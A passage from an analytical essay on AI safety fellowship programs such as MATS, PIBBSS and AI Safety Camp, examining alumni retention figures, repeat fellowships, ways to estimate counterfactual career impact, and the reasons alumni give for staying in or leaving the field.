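The true figure is probably below 80%, because people who left have less reason to list the fellowship. A physicist who has gone back to physics may not think three months of alignment research belongs on her profile. Some people who stayed may leave it out too. One reader suggested that senior safety researchers might remove it to get fewer messages from strangers, but thought this was less likely.

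Clay defended the 80% by pointing out that MATS had found a very similar share, although he agreed it would be surprising if all nine fellowships did as well as MATS. But the 78% in *MATS alumni impact analysis* comes from people who chose to answer a MATS survey, and Clay's figure comes from people who chose to advertise a safety fellowship. Both groups probably overrepresent people who stayed, so the two figures could agree and both be too high.

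Talos has reported a lower figure, 70% (58 of 83 alumni), apparently the share who found work in the field. Thomas-Walters found this figure in a donation appeal, where Talos had good reason to present its results favorably.

Starting from a complete list of participants would avoid most of the problem with missing people. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* checked the LinkedIn pages, websites and blog posts of all 342 people admitted to an introductory course. *USEQIP* (2026), a paper on an undergraduate summer school in quantum information, used similar public sources and found 320 of 387 alumni. With 17% missing, the lowest and highest possible retention rates are only 17 percentage points apart. For Clay's dataset the gap is at least 50 points. The programs have participant lists, but Clay presumably didn't have access to them.

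Clay doesn't give a separate rate for each fellowship, so even a reliable 80% would be very weak evidence about people recruited from other disciplines. Only 31 of the profiles, fewer than 5%, are of PIBBSS alumni. If all 31 had left AI safety, the overall figure would still be 80% if 84% of everyone else had stayed.

### Thirty people at frontier labs

One reader thought the most important missing number was how many alumni worked for frontier labs, and in which roles. Clay estimated that 4.5% did, or around 30 people, not counting those explicitly on safety teams.

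This figure isn't an estimate of how many work on capabilities, because it could include a lab's lawyers and policy staff and leaves out anyone doing capabilities research at a smaller company. Some of the 30 may also be among the 80% in AI safety, as a policy researcher at a lab might be.

Dividing 80% by 4.5% gives about 18 people in AI safety for each person at a frontier lab outside the safety teams. This isn't comparable to the ratio of 8 to 1 for MATS, because Clay's dataset includes many people from governance and journalism programs, who are unlikely to join a pretraining team whatever they think of it. If all 30 people at frontier labs outside the safety teams had come from MATS, they would be 14% of its profiles. The reader asked for a breakdown by company and role, and Clay offered to look at the data again, but he does not appear to have published one.

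### Second fellowships

Clay's figures on repeat fellowships depend less on judgement, because a profile either lists a second program or doesn't. Of the 647 people, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 had done both.

| Fellowship | Profiles | Any other fellowship | One before | One after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 45 (20.6%) | 33 (15.1%) | 15 (6.9%) |
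| ERA | 84 | 25 (29.8%) | 8 (9.5%) | 17 (20.2%) |
| PIBBSS | 31 | 8 (25.8%) | 5 (16.1%) | 3 (9.7%) |
| All nine | 647 | 139 (21.5%) | 80 (12.4%) | 72 (11.1%) |

The PIBBSS row is too small to support a comparison, since each of its 31 people accounts for more than three percentage points. Even if the 31 were a random sample of a much larger group of alumni, which they aren't, three out of 31 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 25%. That range includes both the MATS rate and the ERA rate, which is three times as high. We therefore can't tell from this row whether people from other disciplines are more or less likely than others to need a second fellowship.

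The count of earlier fellowships is probably too low for every program. It includes programs outside the nine, such as SPAR and AI Safety Camp, but Clay notes that people are much less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn. This weakens his suggestion that late-stage fellowships mostly recruit people who haven't done a fellowship before.

He may have counted some people twice when he tallied links between particular programs. He reports nine links between GovAI and IAPS, but only four of the 12 IAPS alumni had done any other fellowship.

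Clay wrote that having more than 10% of fellows go on to another fellowship "doesn't feel enormously efficient". He had chosen programs that were supposed to lead to a job, so a second fellowship could be a sign that the first hadn't worked. Places are also scarce, as MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 program and made about 120 offers. Each second fellowship leaves one fewer place for newcomers, who might include a biologist with no other way into the field.

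One less worried reader described a fellowship as funding and mentorship for a career change. The reader said some people would need one fellowship (about three months) and others two (about six months), while some would change careers later or not at all. Another reader compared repeat fellowships to students doing several internships before graduating.

Some programs, including Pivotal and MATS, already plan for a longer transition by offering extensions. In a recent Pivotal cohort, 70% of the fellows who applied for an extension received funding to continue their projects for up to six months. An extension presumably doesn't count as another fellowship in Clay's data, so the 11.1% understates how many people needed more time than one standard fellowship provides.

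The difference between ERA and MATS also suggests that some people move from less advanced fellowships to more advanced ones. ERA alumni more often did their other fellowship afterwards, while MATS alumni more often did theirs before. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a forum post from August 2026, puts MATS and PIBBSS in its most advanced stage and SPAR one stage lower. Its author used Claude to find the fellowships and calls the placement "somewhat vibes based", but the 13 links between MATS and SPAR fit this progression. GovAI fits it less well, since 15 people had done another fellowship before and 12 did one afterwards.

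Six months seems reasonable for someone changing disciplines, and a neuroscientist who couldn't learn enough machine learning in one summer might well benefit from a second program. But some people may take another fellowship mainly for the stipend, as one reader suspected, and a research grant might suit them better. Clay doesn't report how many repeat fellows later found jobs, a figure that would help to separate these cases.

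Second fellowships also make the 80% retention figure harder to interpret, because a person doing one is working in AI safety but still doesn't have a job there. Most of the 72 people who did a second fellowship had probably finished it by the summer of 2025. If none had, and Clay had counted them all as working in the field, then no longer counting them as retained would lower retention from 80% to 69%.

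### Time and academic background

Clay gives a single retention figure that combines people who finished years ago with people who had only just started. He lists questions that others could answer with his data, including how many people remain after one, two and three years and how academic background affects people's paths through fellowships. He also leaves open the question of counterfactual effect. He shares the raw data on request, but nobody appears to have published a breakdown by time since the program or by home field.

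The closest thing to retention data is a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025, which reports results for 106 people by cohort. Nine of the ten respondents from the summer 2023 cohort worked at an AI safety organisation, as did all 15 whose latest cohort was the main summer 2025 program. Taken at face value, this would mean that hardly anyone leaves AI safety within two years.

There are good reasons not to take it literally. The same table puts about 81% of respondents at frontier labs, so most must be counted in both categories, and the written summary below it puts the share working at AI safety organisations at 50% to "80%+". MATS also warns that the people who answered were mostly engaged or successful alumni. The results don't include the disciplines respondents came from.

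Better data may become available. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in reply to Thomas-Walters that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis. Kairos, another organisation in the audit, is building a database of program participants and job applicants who agree to share their information. But Clay's dataset may already be enough to study academic background. LinkedIn profiles usually list degrees, so someone with access to the dataset could sort most of the 647 alumni by home field without contacting anyone.

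## Whether the programs changed anyone's career

Retention rates don't show whether a program changed anyone's career, because nobody can observe the career a physicist who took a fellowship would have had without it. Programs have mostly relied on their alumni's accounts or their organisers' judgement. PIBBSS, for example, estimated that its first summer had made a significant difference to 12 of 20 fellows.

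In a 2026 audit, Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programs, examined how 17 of them measure their own effects. The 17 include PIBBSS, MATS, BlueDot Impact, Talos and ERA.

| What the programs published | Programs out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort started | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
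| The response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats about method beside the main figure | 2 |

The lack of a comparison group matters most, because fixing the other problems would only make the retention rate more accurate. Thomas-Walters used AI to find the programs' figures and then checked each one against the original page, so her most likely mistake would be missing a document.

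Better-funded programs were often less open about their results. BlueDot has raised $35 million and advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", without defining an impactful role or saying how many graduates the figure covers. AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, is the only one of the 17 programs that commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Ryan Kidd of MATS suspected that the camp did so because it had struggled to raise money, and that richer programs had less need to persuade anyone.

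### When a placement adds someone to the field

Thomas-Walters counts a placement as growth in the field only if the alumnus would not have got the role without the program and nobody equally good would have filled it instead.

The first condition should be easier to meet for people who were new to the field. An ecologist with no plans to work on AI is unlikely to move into alignment on her own, but a computer science student who already reads alignment forums may well do so.

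The best evidence comes from BlueDot Impact's 2022 introductory course on alignment. BlueDot estimated that 18 of the 342 people it admitted already worked on AI safety, and that 123 did so roughly full time by early 2024. Of the 105 who entered the field in between, 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to. The other 20 had shown no interest in such a career, and BlueDot believes that most of them would not be in AI safety without the course. It claims only to have helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

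By the organisers' estimate, the course met the first condition for at most about one in five of its new entrants, all of them from the group that had shown no interest in an AI safety career. The organisers were judging their own program, though, and even the 20 had at least heard of alignment, since they had applied for a course on it.

People new to the field are probably also less likely to stay. BlueDot doesn't say how many of the 342 had no interest in an AI safety career at the start, so nobody can work out what share of them it converted. Suppose one program admits 20 enthusiasts, of whom 16 stay and 13 would have entered the field anyway. Another admits 20 newcomers, of whom seven stay and one would have entered anyway. The second program has added six people to the field and the first only three, but a funder who compared only retention rates would choose the first, because it kept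 80% of its participants and the second kept 35%.

How much this helps cross-disciplinary programs depends on how many of their fellows are new to the field. Many of the first PIBBSS fellows were, and the law professor Gabriel Weil was new to it professionally. But Yevgeny Liokumovich had already written a preprint on AI safety when he arrived. Even introductory courses mostly reach people with some connection to the field. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, 90% of those on one summer course had already had some contact with AI safety or with effective altruism, a movement that has supplied much of the field's money and people. But having some contact with the field doesn't mean planning a career in it, and a neuroscientist who has been to one talk may still need a fellowship to change direction.

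The second condition is about employers. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek. She thinks the field is short of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research programs in 2026. If that is right, a junior alumnus who gets a safety job has often been chosen over someone about as good.

The gains alumni report partly fit this worry. In a 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Better skills may produce better research whoever gets the job, but a stronger résumé mainly helps its owner get the job instead of somebody else. It also saves employers some effort in choosing, a benefit that Thomas-Walters accepted when a reader raised it.

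Bridges have an advantage here because they don't take anyone's safety job. If Weil had never joined Touro, its torts professor would presumably be writing about something other than AI. Weil's research on AI liability is therefore almost all gain, provided that the fellowship led him to it. Founders can also meet the second condition, by creating new jobs. A physicist living on a research grant is a less clear case, because she takes money from another project, though probably from the weakest one that would otherwise have received funding.

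None of the 17 programs has published anything on the second condition. The closest attempt Thomas-Walters found was by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 hires of people the employer wasn't otherwise considering. She suggests asking hiring managers, when they make an offer, who else was in the final group and what they would have done if the candidate hadn't applied.

### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

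AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a research project for a few weeks under a mentor. Its organisers paid $10,000 for an assessment of the camp by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research. Yagudin and Arb's other director, Gavin Leech, are both alumni of the camp. Holton investigated independently, but Arb invited both directors and the organisers to comment before publication.

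Arb first ran a survey, which 24 people answered, about 10% of everyone who had ever taken part. To avoid relying on their answers, it also checked the careers of 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, whether or not they had replied. It looked for people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp but had published something afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. It then excluded those who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might already have been moving into AI safety.

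| Measure | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents with AI safety work or a side project in it | 17 of 24 | 71% |
| Respondents who called the camp pivotal to their starting alignment work | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same four as a share of all participants | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |
| Tracked participants who first published after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| The same, without those who had earlier research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |

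Arb trusted the last of these most. It concluded with 70% confidence that 5% to 10% of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

The 71% and the 7.9% both describe AI Safety Camp, but a program that published only the first would look about nine times as effective as one that published only the second. Who answered the survey explains some of the gap but not most of it, because about two thirds of the tracked participants had also written something on AI or AI safety. Another eight of the 24 respondents said that the camp had nudged them but that they were already heading toward safety research. If MATS or PIBBSS has a similar gap, its counterfactual effect could be far below its retention rate.

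Even 7.9% may overstate the camp's effect. Arb warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so someone who publishes for the first time afterwards might have done so without it. The assessment has no comparison group to show how often that happens. If 5% of similar people who didn't attend had also started publishing, the camp's effect would be about three percentage points.

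The figure could be too low for other reasons. It is based on publications, so it can miss people who went into policy or work on unpublished projects. Arb also assumed that established researchers gain nothing from the camp. That assumption would work poorly for PIBBSS, where a neuroscientist with a few machine learning papers might count as having research experience in a related field and be left out of the estimate, even if the fellowship had greatly changed her work.

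Arb put the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, or between $6,000 and $60,000 under its most and least favorable assumptions. If half of those eight people would have joined the field anyway, each of these figures doubles. BlueDot's course cost about £440 per student in 2022, or around £7,500 for each of the 20 entrants who had shown no earlier interest. These figures don't prove that the course is better value, because the two estimates rest on different kinds of judgement.

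Programs also share alumni. One reader of Arb's assessment started in alignment at the camp while taking an introductory course, then did two rounds of MATS and later lived on research grants. Each program could reasonably be credited with helping.

The audit prompted at least one more program, ML4Good, to publish an assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good runs eight-day residential courses for people from various backgrounds. According to the organisation, the assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to allow for people who didn't reply, a full cost per outcome and caveats about the method. ML4Good chose its measures before the alumni survey but not before the courses. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good aims to include one for its next cohort.

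### Comparing fellows with people who almost got in

Programs already know of people who resemble their fellows but didn't take part. They reject most applicants, usually after scoring them, and the applicants they narrowly reject should be much like the last few they admit.

Thomas-Walters would first choose the outcome to measure, such as whether a person works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, with publications as a second measure. The program should publish these choices before anyone sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever definition makes it look best.

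Next, the program takes an old admissions round, finds the cut-off score and lists, say, the 20 people just above it and the 20 just below. It checks that the two groups had similar training and similar involvement in AI safety when they applied. Then somebody looks up all 40 in the same public sources. Ideally that person doesn't know who got in. A LinkedIn profile may list the fellowship, so a colleague could delete that line first.

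Suppose 12 of the 20 fellows (60%) now work on AI safety, along with nine of the 20 near misses (45%). The program's estimated effect is the difference, 15 percentage points or three people. The other nine fellows working on AI safety would probably have done so anyway, so the program would account for a quarter of its retention rate.

The fellows still scored slightly higher than the near misses, which could explain some of the difference in outcomes. Researchers can correct for this with a regression discontinuity design, which uses applicants with a wider range of scores. They plot the outcome against the score, fit one line to applicants below the cut-off and another to those above it, and measure the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. Applicants with higher scores may do better on both sides of the cut-off, but only admission should change abruptly there.

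Both methods assume that small differences in score mean little, and some evidence from AI safety supports this. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior ones. The average rating barely changed over time, but individual ratings often moved by a point or more out of ten. The two people who eventually did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

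Studies of academic funding have used applicant records in this way. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* uses the evaluation committee's ranking to compare researchers who narrowly won a Dutch grant for up to two years abroad with those who narrowly missed it. *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career* (Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues, 2018) uses American government records of people who applied for biomedical fellowships between 1996 and 2008, and finds that the fellowships improved recipients' later prospects in research.

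PIBBSS would need to change the outcome measure. Weil and Liokumovich both kept their university posts, so they would count as failures if the program counted only full-time safety jobs. A second measure could include anyone who publishes or teaches on AI safety while staying in their original field, as long as the program also applied it to applicants it narrowly rejected. Eighteen months may also be too soon to measure outcomes for academics, since much of Liokumovich's work on AI safety became visible only after about two years.

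Some near misses also apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 (26%) had applied before. Rejected applicants who get in later or join a similar program make the accepted and rejected groups more alike, which hides part of the effect. The usual remedy is to leave them in the rejected group and report how many there were. Rejection could also make the program seem more useful than it was. A biologist discouraged by rejection may go back to biology, when she would have kept looking had she never applied.

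Following applicants' careers also raises a privacy concern, because they gave their details for admissions decisions, not for this purpose. Thomas-Walters says a program should ask past applicants for fresh consent or document a legal justification, and should never report on individuals. She recommends adding a checkbox to the application form for future rounds.

### How many people it would take

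In the example with 40 people, a difference of three could easily be chance. Researchers often plan a study to have 80% power at the 5% level. This gives it a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap of the expected size, and a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm if there is no gap. If p₁ and p₂ are the two retention rates, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

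The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For rates of 60% and 45%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4875 ÷ 0.0225, or about 170 people per group. The table shows how large the gap would have to be for smaller groups, assuming that 60% of fellows stayed.

| People in each group | Comparable to | Smallest gap the study could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | The first PIBBSS cohort | About 40 points |
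| 73 | All the alumni PIBBSS reports | About 23 points |
| 120 | One recent MATS cohort | About 18 points |
| 170 | | About 15 points |

A comparison of 73 PIBBSS alumni with 73 near misses could reliably detect the fellowship's effect only if no more than about 37% of the near misses had gone into AI safety. If the true rates were 60% for alumni and 45% for near misses, a study of that size would miss the difference more than half the time. Readers might then conclude that the fellowship doesn't work, when the study was too small to tell.

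Even 73 is an optimistic count, because it assumes that every alumnus only just got in. If half of them were clear admissions, only about 36 would be useful for the comparison. The required sample also grows if some near misses later do an equally effective fellowship. If a fifth of them do, the rate among near misses rises from 45% to 48%, the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the number needed in each group goes up from 170 to about 270.

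Thomas-Walters's answer is to pool several programs, though this would reveal less about each one. That could be a serious drawback for cross-disciplinary fellowships, because MATS has far more fellows than PIBBSS and a pooled result would mostly describe people with technical training who were already interested in AI safety. The analysis would have to record each applicant's home field and report newcomers separately, and there might be too few newcomers for a reliable result.

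Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. One reader of the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to answer a survey. At that rate, surveying 340 people, enough for two groups of 170, would cost $17,000, about 1% of what Open Philanthropy recommended for the 2025 PIBBSS fellowship. Looking people up in public sources might cost less. The course described in the *ML Safety Scholars* retrospective got every graduate to complete its final survey by making the stipend depend on it. A program can do that only while it is still paying people, so this approach wouldn't work for rejected applicants or for alumni two years later.

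### What people who run programs said

Several readers of the audit doubted that people near the cut-off are the right ones to study. One, who had worked with ML4Good, wrote that its courses exist mainly for the best three participants, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined, and that a near-miss comparison would never include anyone like them. The same reader pointed out that some programs admit everyone above a certain standard instead of filling a fixed number of places, which makes the cut-off less arbitrary than Thomas-Walters had assumed. The reader agreed, though, that the 15th and 16th candidates probably differ little.

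Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter AI safety without help, so a program may make the most difference to people near the cut-off. She accepted that the method measures the effect only for those people. Such an estimate would help a funder decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the program should exist.

Her reply seems right for a talented machine learning student, who has plenty of other routes into alignment. It is less convincing for the few "hits" PIBBSS hoped for, since a senior scholar from another field can be both exceptional and unlikely to have come without the program. The near-miss comparison would leave out any such scholar who was an easy choice for the admissions team. PIBBSS would need to study these cases one by one, looking at what each scholar was working on before and asking colleagues what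 the scholar would probably have done without the program.

When another reader proposed a randomised trial, Kidd objected that mentors, not MATS staff, decide which fellows to take. He said MATS can't ask mentors to accept people at random because they are volunteers and scarcer than good applicants. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her design uses decisions mentors have already made and doesn't change who gets in.

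Mentors' choices complicate the analysis because MATS had no single cut-off in summer 2026. Each research group ranked its own applicants, made offers to those at the top and put others on a waiting list. The natural comparison is therefore between the last person a group admitted and the first it left waiting. If a group had only one place, these are its first and second choices, who may be less closely matched than two adjacent applicants in the middle of a long list.

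Kidd also says that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety sooner, including many who would have arrived eventually. In a comment on Arb's assessment, he noted that many rejected applicants are very capable researchers or engineers, some with experience in AI safety. Several years later, both accepted and rejected applicants might be working in the field, so comparing them then could miss the time MATS had saved.

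Thomas-Walters replied that speed is easy to include, because a study can measure how long each person took to get a first safety job. She also suggested using this measure to check alumni's own estimates, such as those of the 10% who told MATS that it had brought a publication forward by more than six months. It would be sensible to compare the fellows and the near misses more than once. If the fellows are ahead at 18 months and the near misses have caught up by year three, the program has saved time without adding people to the field. That may matter a lot to someone who expects very powerful AI within a few years. Speed is less relevant in the case of an ecologist who would never have entered the field without the program, because the program didn't bring forward a move that would have happened anyway.

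Some evidence may not be public. Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS, has investigated MATS's impact several times in great detail and never shared the investigations. He expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He also thought that a funder with deep knowledge of AI safety might judge a program better than an independent evaluator without it. Other readers disagreed, and one argued that choosing between grants is a different job from measuring what a program caused.

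Kidd is in a position to know about the MATS investigations, so the audit's finding of zero comparison groups applies only to public studies, and unpublished ones may exist. But he didn't say whether any of the investigations followed rejected applicants, and even a very detailed study of alumni alone would lack a comparison group, as the published surveys do. Thomas-Walters would like Coefficient Giving to publish the investigations so that programs can learn from one another. MATS could also start with its own records. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* explains that the program tracks papers by fellows from several cohorts and links them to their applications, so to compare publications it would only have to look up the papers of applicants it narrowly rejected.

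## Reasons given for staying and leaving

Without comparison groups, explanations of why some fellows stay in alignment and others leave come mostly from organisers, who describe what they think worked, and alumni, who describe what helped them or what they still need. In a 2026 analysis of where its alumni go, MATS warns readers to treat alumni's accounts of what the program did for them as subjective.

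Most of the alumni who give reasons are still in the field. No program appears to have asked the fellows who went back to physics or biology why they left. The reasons given for leaving are therefore mainly guesses by organisers and complaints by people who hadn't left or hadn't yet entered the field.

A few of the reasons do have some comparison behind them, but none of the comparisons measured whether people stayed in alignment.

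| Reason | Evidence | Outcome compared |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing some machine learning beforehand | Organisers' judgement of about five projects | Research progress |
| More research experience | Organisers' judgement of successive cohorts | Quality of research |
| Working in person | Organisers' judgement of successive cohorts | Research and motivation |
| The cost of changing field | Statistical studies of scientists and PhD applicants | Citations, admission, graduation |
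| A reference from the new field | One statistical study, and interviews with employers | Admission to a PhD |
| A concrete project, peers and mentors | Alumni ratings and remarks | None |
| Funding, jobs and collaborators | Alumni remarks and interviews | None |
| Burnout | A small survey and anecdotes | None |

### Who gets in

The PIBBSS organisers sorted the 2022 fellows' projects by subject. About nine were on theories of agency, complex systems or the nature of minds, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Another five or so tried to apply ideas from fields like cognitive science and evolutionary biology to the kind of AI systems that companies build. Results in this group were more mixed, and PIBBSS reported a strong correlation between a project's success and the fellow's earlier experience of machine learning.

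The organisers thought the difference was largely one of vocabulary. A decision theorist who works on the theory of agents can use concepts she already has, because alignment researchers ask similar questions in similar terms. An evolutionary biologist who wants to explain something about how a neural network learns must first understand its training well enough to work out what corresponds to selection or to a population.

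This comparison covers about five projects, and the people judging the results presumably knew each fellow's background. It also measures progress over a summer, not whether fellows stayed in the field. The two could be connected, since a fellow whose project fails may conclude that she has nothing to offer. One 2023 fellow wrote that some methods from computational neuroscience might not be useful for studying AI models. But the same fellow saw a possible route to a general theory of biological and artificial networks, so this doubt wasn't necessarily a reason to leave.

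After the first summer, PIBBSS planned to give more weight to machine learning experience when choosing fellows for projects of this kind. This probably improves the projects, but it also favors people who were already moving toward AI and might have entered alignment without the fellowship.

The organisers also cite seniority as a factor. In 2022, fellows with little research experience had a harder time and would have benefited from more structure. PIBBSS credited the more complete research of the 2024 fellows to their greater seniority. But the 2024 program also had a dedicated director and three months in a shared London office, and either could have improved the research. Seniority may even reduce retention, because a senior fellow is more likely to have a post to go back to.

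The organisers were also wary of fellows with obligations elsewhere. Someone with a thesis to finish may put fewer hours into the project, or choose a topic and format that their home department will value. The organisers suspected that this was why the first fellows favoured papers over forum posts, which delayed feedback from alignment researchers. Writing papers may also make it easier for a fellow to return to their original field, since a biology department is more likely to give credit for a paper than for a post. One MATS alumnus reported that taking time away from a PhD for unrelated work had slightly affected their relationship with their supervisor.

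Academic incentives can also help people stay. The special issue of *Philosophical Studies* let D'Alessandro write about AI safety without harming his prospects in philosophy. These incentives are probably less likely to pull researchers out of alignment if their home field has a respectable place to publish alignment research.

### Refine's zero out of five

Refine, a program that the AI safety company Conjecture ran for five participants in 2022, is a rare case in which the founder called his own program a failure and published his reasons. In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, he wrote that he had wanted to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own, rather than more people to follow established approaches. He had therefore looked for very resourceful thinkers who were unorthodox by the field's standards.

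| A few weeks after the program | Participants |
|---|---|
| Pursuing their own research ideas, which were not radically different from established ones | 2 |
| Still developing a research idea | 1 |
| Had found a neglected opportunity to help build up the field | 1 |
| Felt they needed more skills before working directly on alignment | 1 |

The founder wrote that none of the five participants had met his target. A program that reported retention could have said that four of the five (80%) were still in the field, or all five if it counted the one who was still building skills. Neither figure would mean much so soon after the program, especially since some participants had been working on alignment before they joined.

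The founder blamed himself for not pursuing his goal, starting with the advertising. He had recruited through websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where concern about AI risk is common. The applicants were alike in many ways, and he thought this approach could never have attracted a linguist or a sociologist.

He also thought he should have selected more strongly for people who could tolerate the emotional and material difficulties of independent research, generate their own ideas and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each had at least one to improve. The program had consisted mostly of discussing two of his own frameworks and giving feedback on ideas. He now thought it should have begun with explicit exercises, a tour of existing research and an effort to find holes in people's models of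 the problem.

The advertising is a better explanation of who applied than of what they produced. Refine had no participants from distant fields, so its founder couldn't compare the ideas of such people with those of the participants he had. PIBBSS did recruit from distant fields, and its experience suggests a different difficulty, which is that ideas from those fields are hard to apply to present-day AI.

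Others judged Refine less harshly. One commenter, who had discussed the program with its founder, expected very few people to find a truly new direction even if the organisers did everything right. The commenter expected the most common kind of success to be a variation on an existing approach, and by that standard two of the five participants had succeeded within weeks. Another commenter would have judged the program by asking established researchers whether the participants seemed well on their way to something promising. Both commenters thought the program had been too short.

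The founder reported that participants had written about 25 posts for the Alignment Forum, where much of the field publishes, and that every participant said the program had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. He still decided against another cohort because his own research seemed a better use of his time and he thought MATS was already training conceptual researchers well. The only gap he expected MATS to leave was outreach to people with very different backgrounds, which he thought PIBBSS might manage.

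### Peers, mentors and projects

In MATS's survey of alumni from its first four programs, 82% of respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72% said the same of mentorship. Most respondents (63%) had met a research collaborator through the program, but 15% had made none of the kinds of connection the survey asked about.

One MATS alumnus found independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said they probably wouldn't have been as committed to a career in AI safety without the people they had met through the program.

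The ratings can't show how common that is. Someone who enjoyed their peers' company but returned to physics could have rated them just as highly. The same survey asked what people were doing now, so MATS could compare the ratings from those who stayed and those who left, but it doesn't appear to have published them separately. The comparison would be rough because few respondents were outside alignment research.

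The less helpful mentors generally had very little time for their scholars or less mentoring experience. In 2023, PIBBSS let a handful of fellows work without a mentor because the organisers trusted them to work independently, and Nora and Dusan thought this had gone well. A postdoc who has run her own projects may need a mentor less than the typical MATS scholar does, but she would still need someone to tell her what alignment researchers already know.

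PIBBSS fellows spent more time together each year from 2022, when a shared office in Prague was optional, to 2024. The organisers, Nora and Dusan, believed that the 2023 fellows' six weeks in Prague had contributed significantly to their research and to their motivation to work on AI risk. Comparing the 2022 and 2023 summers can't isolate the effect of that time together, because the 2023 fellows were also more experienced and the organisers had introduced progress reports, which they credited with improving the research too.

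Sharing a building doesn't seem to be enough to make a cohort cohesive. Feedback on the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship included a need for better cohesion. PIBBSS had cut that year's closing retreat to save money, and later wrote that a clear ending was more valuable than it had realised.

A 2023 fellow gave the fullest account of how a project might lead someone to stay. Running experiments on language models had given the fellow a concrete reason to learn new skills and a good sense of what full-time alignment research is like. This experience, and the research community they found through the fellowship, had made them more confident about working in the field. After the first summer, the organisers had similarly concluded that concentrating on research is a healthy way to change people's careers as a side effect. But the organisers chose which remarks to publish, and the fellow was describing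 their confidence at the end of the summer, before looking for a job.

The stipend seems to have been less of an attraction, at least at MATS. In the alumni survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend, when the program was paying $4,800 a month in summer 2023. But they were answering a hypothetical question after being paid, and the survey didn't include people who couldn't afford to come. MATS fellows are also mostly young, and a neuroscientist with children and a salaried post would probably find it harder to work unpaid.

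### Money and company afterwards

Many of the reasons people give for leaving concern what happens after the stipend ends. *I'm leaving AI alignment*, by someone who tried for four years to become an alignment researcher, describes funding as "the main requirement" because it makes everything else possible. The writer had nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. This is one person's story and predates the current fellowships, but it is one of the few accounts by someone who decided to leave.

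Short-term grants can be stressful even for people who receive them. One MATS alumnus had applied for years to any safety job that fitted their constraints, had tried living on short-term grants and found it too stressful, and was starting to doubt that their work would make a difference. An alumnus from another discipline may find it easier to leave in that position than a career alignment specialist would, because their old field may still offer a salary.

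In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, Bene argued that early careers in AI safety resemble insecure postdoc work because people move through short positions, compete for each one and rarely know what comes next. Postdocs tend to have funding for a year or more, whereas many safety fellowships last only three to five months. Bene cited Ryan Kidd's comment that 63% of past MATS scholars had applied for funding as independent researchers straight after the program. On this view, the 80% retention that MATS reports consists largely of people moving between temporary positions.

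Bene based the argument on other people's figures and noted that nobody has published a census of the AI safety workforce by type of contract. The argument is still plausible, and it matters more for people from other disciplines than for most. A physicist who leaves a two-year postdoc for alignment may be giving up one insecure career for another with shorter contracts, though some of the fellowships pay well.

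Researchers cannot depend on another fellowship to fill the gap. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a figure based on its author's unpublished research.

In the MATS survey, 46% of alumni wanted more connections to research collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations. Alumni of the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship asked for more structured support afterwards and more technical help with experiments, and the organisers planned to strengthen both. These requests are good evidence of what alumni find difficult but weaker evidence of why people leave, because most of the MATS respondents were still doing alignment research without the things they asked for.

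Having somewhere to belong may also matter. One MATS alumnus joined LISA, the shared London office, and made friends in several organisations there, who passed on news and advice. Another said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community, and that their interest and involvement had slowed, though this wasn't only the program's fault. The second remark is unusual because it links something about a program to a loss of interest in the field.

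Spending too much time around people in the same field can also be a problem. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a forum post from August 2026, describes someone who came to a summer residency in the San Francisco Bay Area fairly sure of making a major life change to work in the field. They burned out quickly and went back toward a more conventional career. The author didn't think workload alone explained the burnout. Colleagues talked about AI safety over lunch, housemates worked on AI, and evening events covered much the same topics, so it was very hard to stop thinking about work.

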